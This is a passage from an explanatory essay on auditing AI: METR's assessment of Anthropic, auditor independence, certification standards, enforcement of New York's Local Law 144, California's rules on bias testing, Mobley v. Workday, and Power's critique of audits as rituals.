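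METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have interpreted it differently.

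Outsiders can therefore judge METR's reasoning only in part and have to trust its judgement for the rest. It would help to apply XRB's rule that an auditor must keep a file good enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what was done, what it showed and how the auditor reached the main judgements. If Anthropic let a second evaluator read METR's full file, readers would have two independent judgements without seeing the secrets themselves.

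### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's competence

In financial auditing, the company under audit normally pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept this for AI audits if rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. Others have proposed safeguards such as banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government choose the auditor. Government selection goes furthest, because it stops the company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

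An auditor may lack independence even when the company it audits does not pay it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of its research, though it did accept free use of AI models, mostly to analyse data. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) still argues that METR is not meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

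The October review answers some of this, since a captive reviewer would probably not have called the report "far from adequate". It doesn't answer the point about authority, because a company that can end an evaluator's access has some hold over the evaluator even if it never does so. Under XRB's rules, an auditor must disclose any other relationship with the client, as METR did, but must also meet separate independence requirements.

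Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR. The company thinks evaluators should be experts in how evaluations of advanced models can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. These requirements can conflict, because few people have that expertise and many of them have worked at AI companies or know people who work there. One partial solution is a mixed team in which AI specialists examine the models and an experienced auditor with no ties to the industry decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

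A formal system already exists for checking those who audit how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and certification bodies audit companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies. It adds rules on AI, including auditors' competence, to the general standard for certifiers, which bars them from consulting on management systems they certify. A national accreditation body can then check the certifier. But the certificate covers the company's management system, not its individual decisions.

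*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would instead grade audits of the most advanced AI companies on four assurance levels. These range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The four levels are more informative than a choice between "reasonable" and "limited" assurance, because readers learn what kind of dishonesty the audit could have caught. The highest level is still more of an aim than a service anyone can buy.

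### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and employers have wide discretion to decide that a tool falls outside the law. An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer had no duty to publish one or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

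*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law did not define clearly enough which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, vendors and auditors decided among themselves what those terms meant in practice. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

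*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. The department had received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

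The auditors did not prove the 17 potential violations, but the gap between 1 and 17 is too wide to dismiss as a difference in strictness. Complaints were bound to be a weak way to enforce this law, because applicants often don't know that software scored them. An employer that breaks the law by giving no notice also removes the main way they could find out.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first US state law to require this. Far fewer companies build frontier models than hire staff in New York, so Illinois should find it much easier to identify who must be audited, but it will still need people who can tell a good audit from a poor one.

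### What a test file is worth in a lawsuit

Audit evidence also matters when a rejected job applicant sues. Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions. They make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both claims and defences. A court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep automated-decision data for four years, compared with the six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act.

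Suppose an employer tests its hiring tool in January and finds an impact ratio of 0.72 for women. It changes the tool in February, tests it again in March and gets 0.88. A woman whom the tool rejected in April sues. The test records help the employer because they show that it looked for a problem, found one and acted before the dispute began. They don't prove that her rejection was lawful, since the tool could still have treated her unfairly.

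The same file is some of the best evidence a woman rejected in January could have, because it documents a large gap in the version of the tool that rejected her. If the employer had seen the 0.72 and changed nothing, the file would also show that the employer knew about the gap. If the employer had changed the tool again in late March without another test, the 0.88 would apply to a version that no longer existed by April.

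This gives employers a reason not to test, because a test they never run can't be used in court. California's rule reduces that incentive by making the absence of testing relevant too. Some companies have lawyers commission the tests in the hope of keeping the results privileged. But US courts generally do not let a party rely on privileged material in its defence while withholding the rest.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how much evidence such a case can require. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him from more than 100 jobs, sued the company for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had said in a filing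 that its tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to include people processed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. She also ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features.

None of these orders decided whether the software discriminates. The order for a customer list shows that such a case has to start with finding out which employers used which features on which applicants. Selection rates can't be compared without that information, which may be split between the vendor and its customers. An employer that logs the configuration behind each decision could provide it for its own applicants in an afternoon.

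Someone who says a tool rejected them because of their age needs the selection rates, the test data and the version history. A published conclusion that an auditor found nothing materially wrong is a poor substitute, because it contains none of these records.

### Do audits turn into rituals?

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power argues that auditors often examine an organisation's own system for controlling the activity people care about, rather than the activity itself, because documented procedures are much easier to audit. The existence of an audit reassures the public whether or not the underlying work has improved.

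According to Power, this can go wrong in two ways. First, the audit can become detached from the work. A lender might have staff click "income confirmed" on every file, which would produce a perfect log even though the income figures were still out of date. Second, the audit can change the work for the worse. Loan officers might stop using their judgement on seasonal workers, because a refusal under a fixed rule is easier to document than a sensible exception.

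Power also describes a "regress of mistrust", which Lam and colleagues take up. People who distrust a company demand an audit, but then they have to trust the auditor, so they want someone to audit the auditor. Lam and colleagues think secrecy is part of the cause, since neither the procedures nor the results of most AI audits are published. They want audits to use public criteria and at least some of the results to be published, though they concede that disclosure can't guarantee accountability.

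New York's experience supports Power to some extent. An employer can meet the audit requirement by publishing a very poor impact ratio and changing nothing. Verma and colleagues cite Brian Pentland's more favorable account of the same process, in which auditing turns something "inherently untrustworthy" into a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with. That comfort is justified only if an untrustworthy system would have failed the audit.

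The objection is much weaker when auditors test outcomes. If an auditor draws refusals at random and compares them with payslips from the applicants, the lender can't pass just by clicking "income confirmed". Such an audit costs more, which is one reason auditors examine procedures instead. Good procedures can reduce the cost because the auditor needs fewer payslips, but some evidence must still come from outside the lender.

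Checking auditors also need not require an endless series of further audits. The Comptroller checked the work of the department that was supposed to check employers, and that one extra layer was enough to expose the problem. Nobody had to audit the Comptroller first, because the Comptroller's office had reviewed the same 32 companies and published its findings. Rechecking a small random share of private auditors' audits would work the same way.

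A regulator could measure how well an auditor catches wrong decisions. With the lender's agreement, it could plant 20 refusals it knows to be wrong among the files and count how many the auditor reports. An auditor who misses most of them has been checking paperwork rather than the decisions themselves, and the regulator would have good reason to reopen that auditor's earlier clean conclusions.
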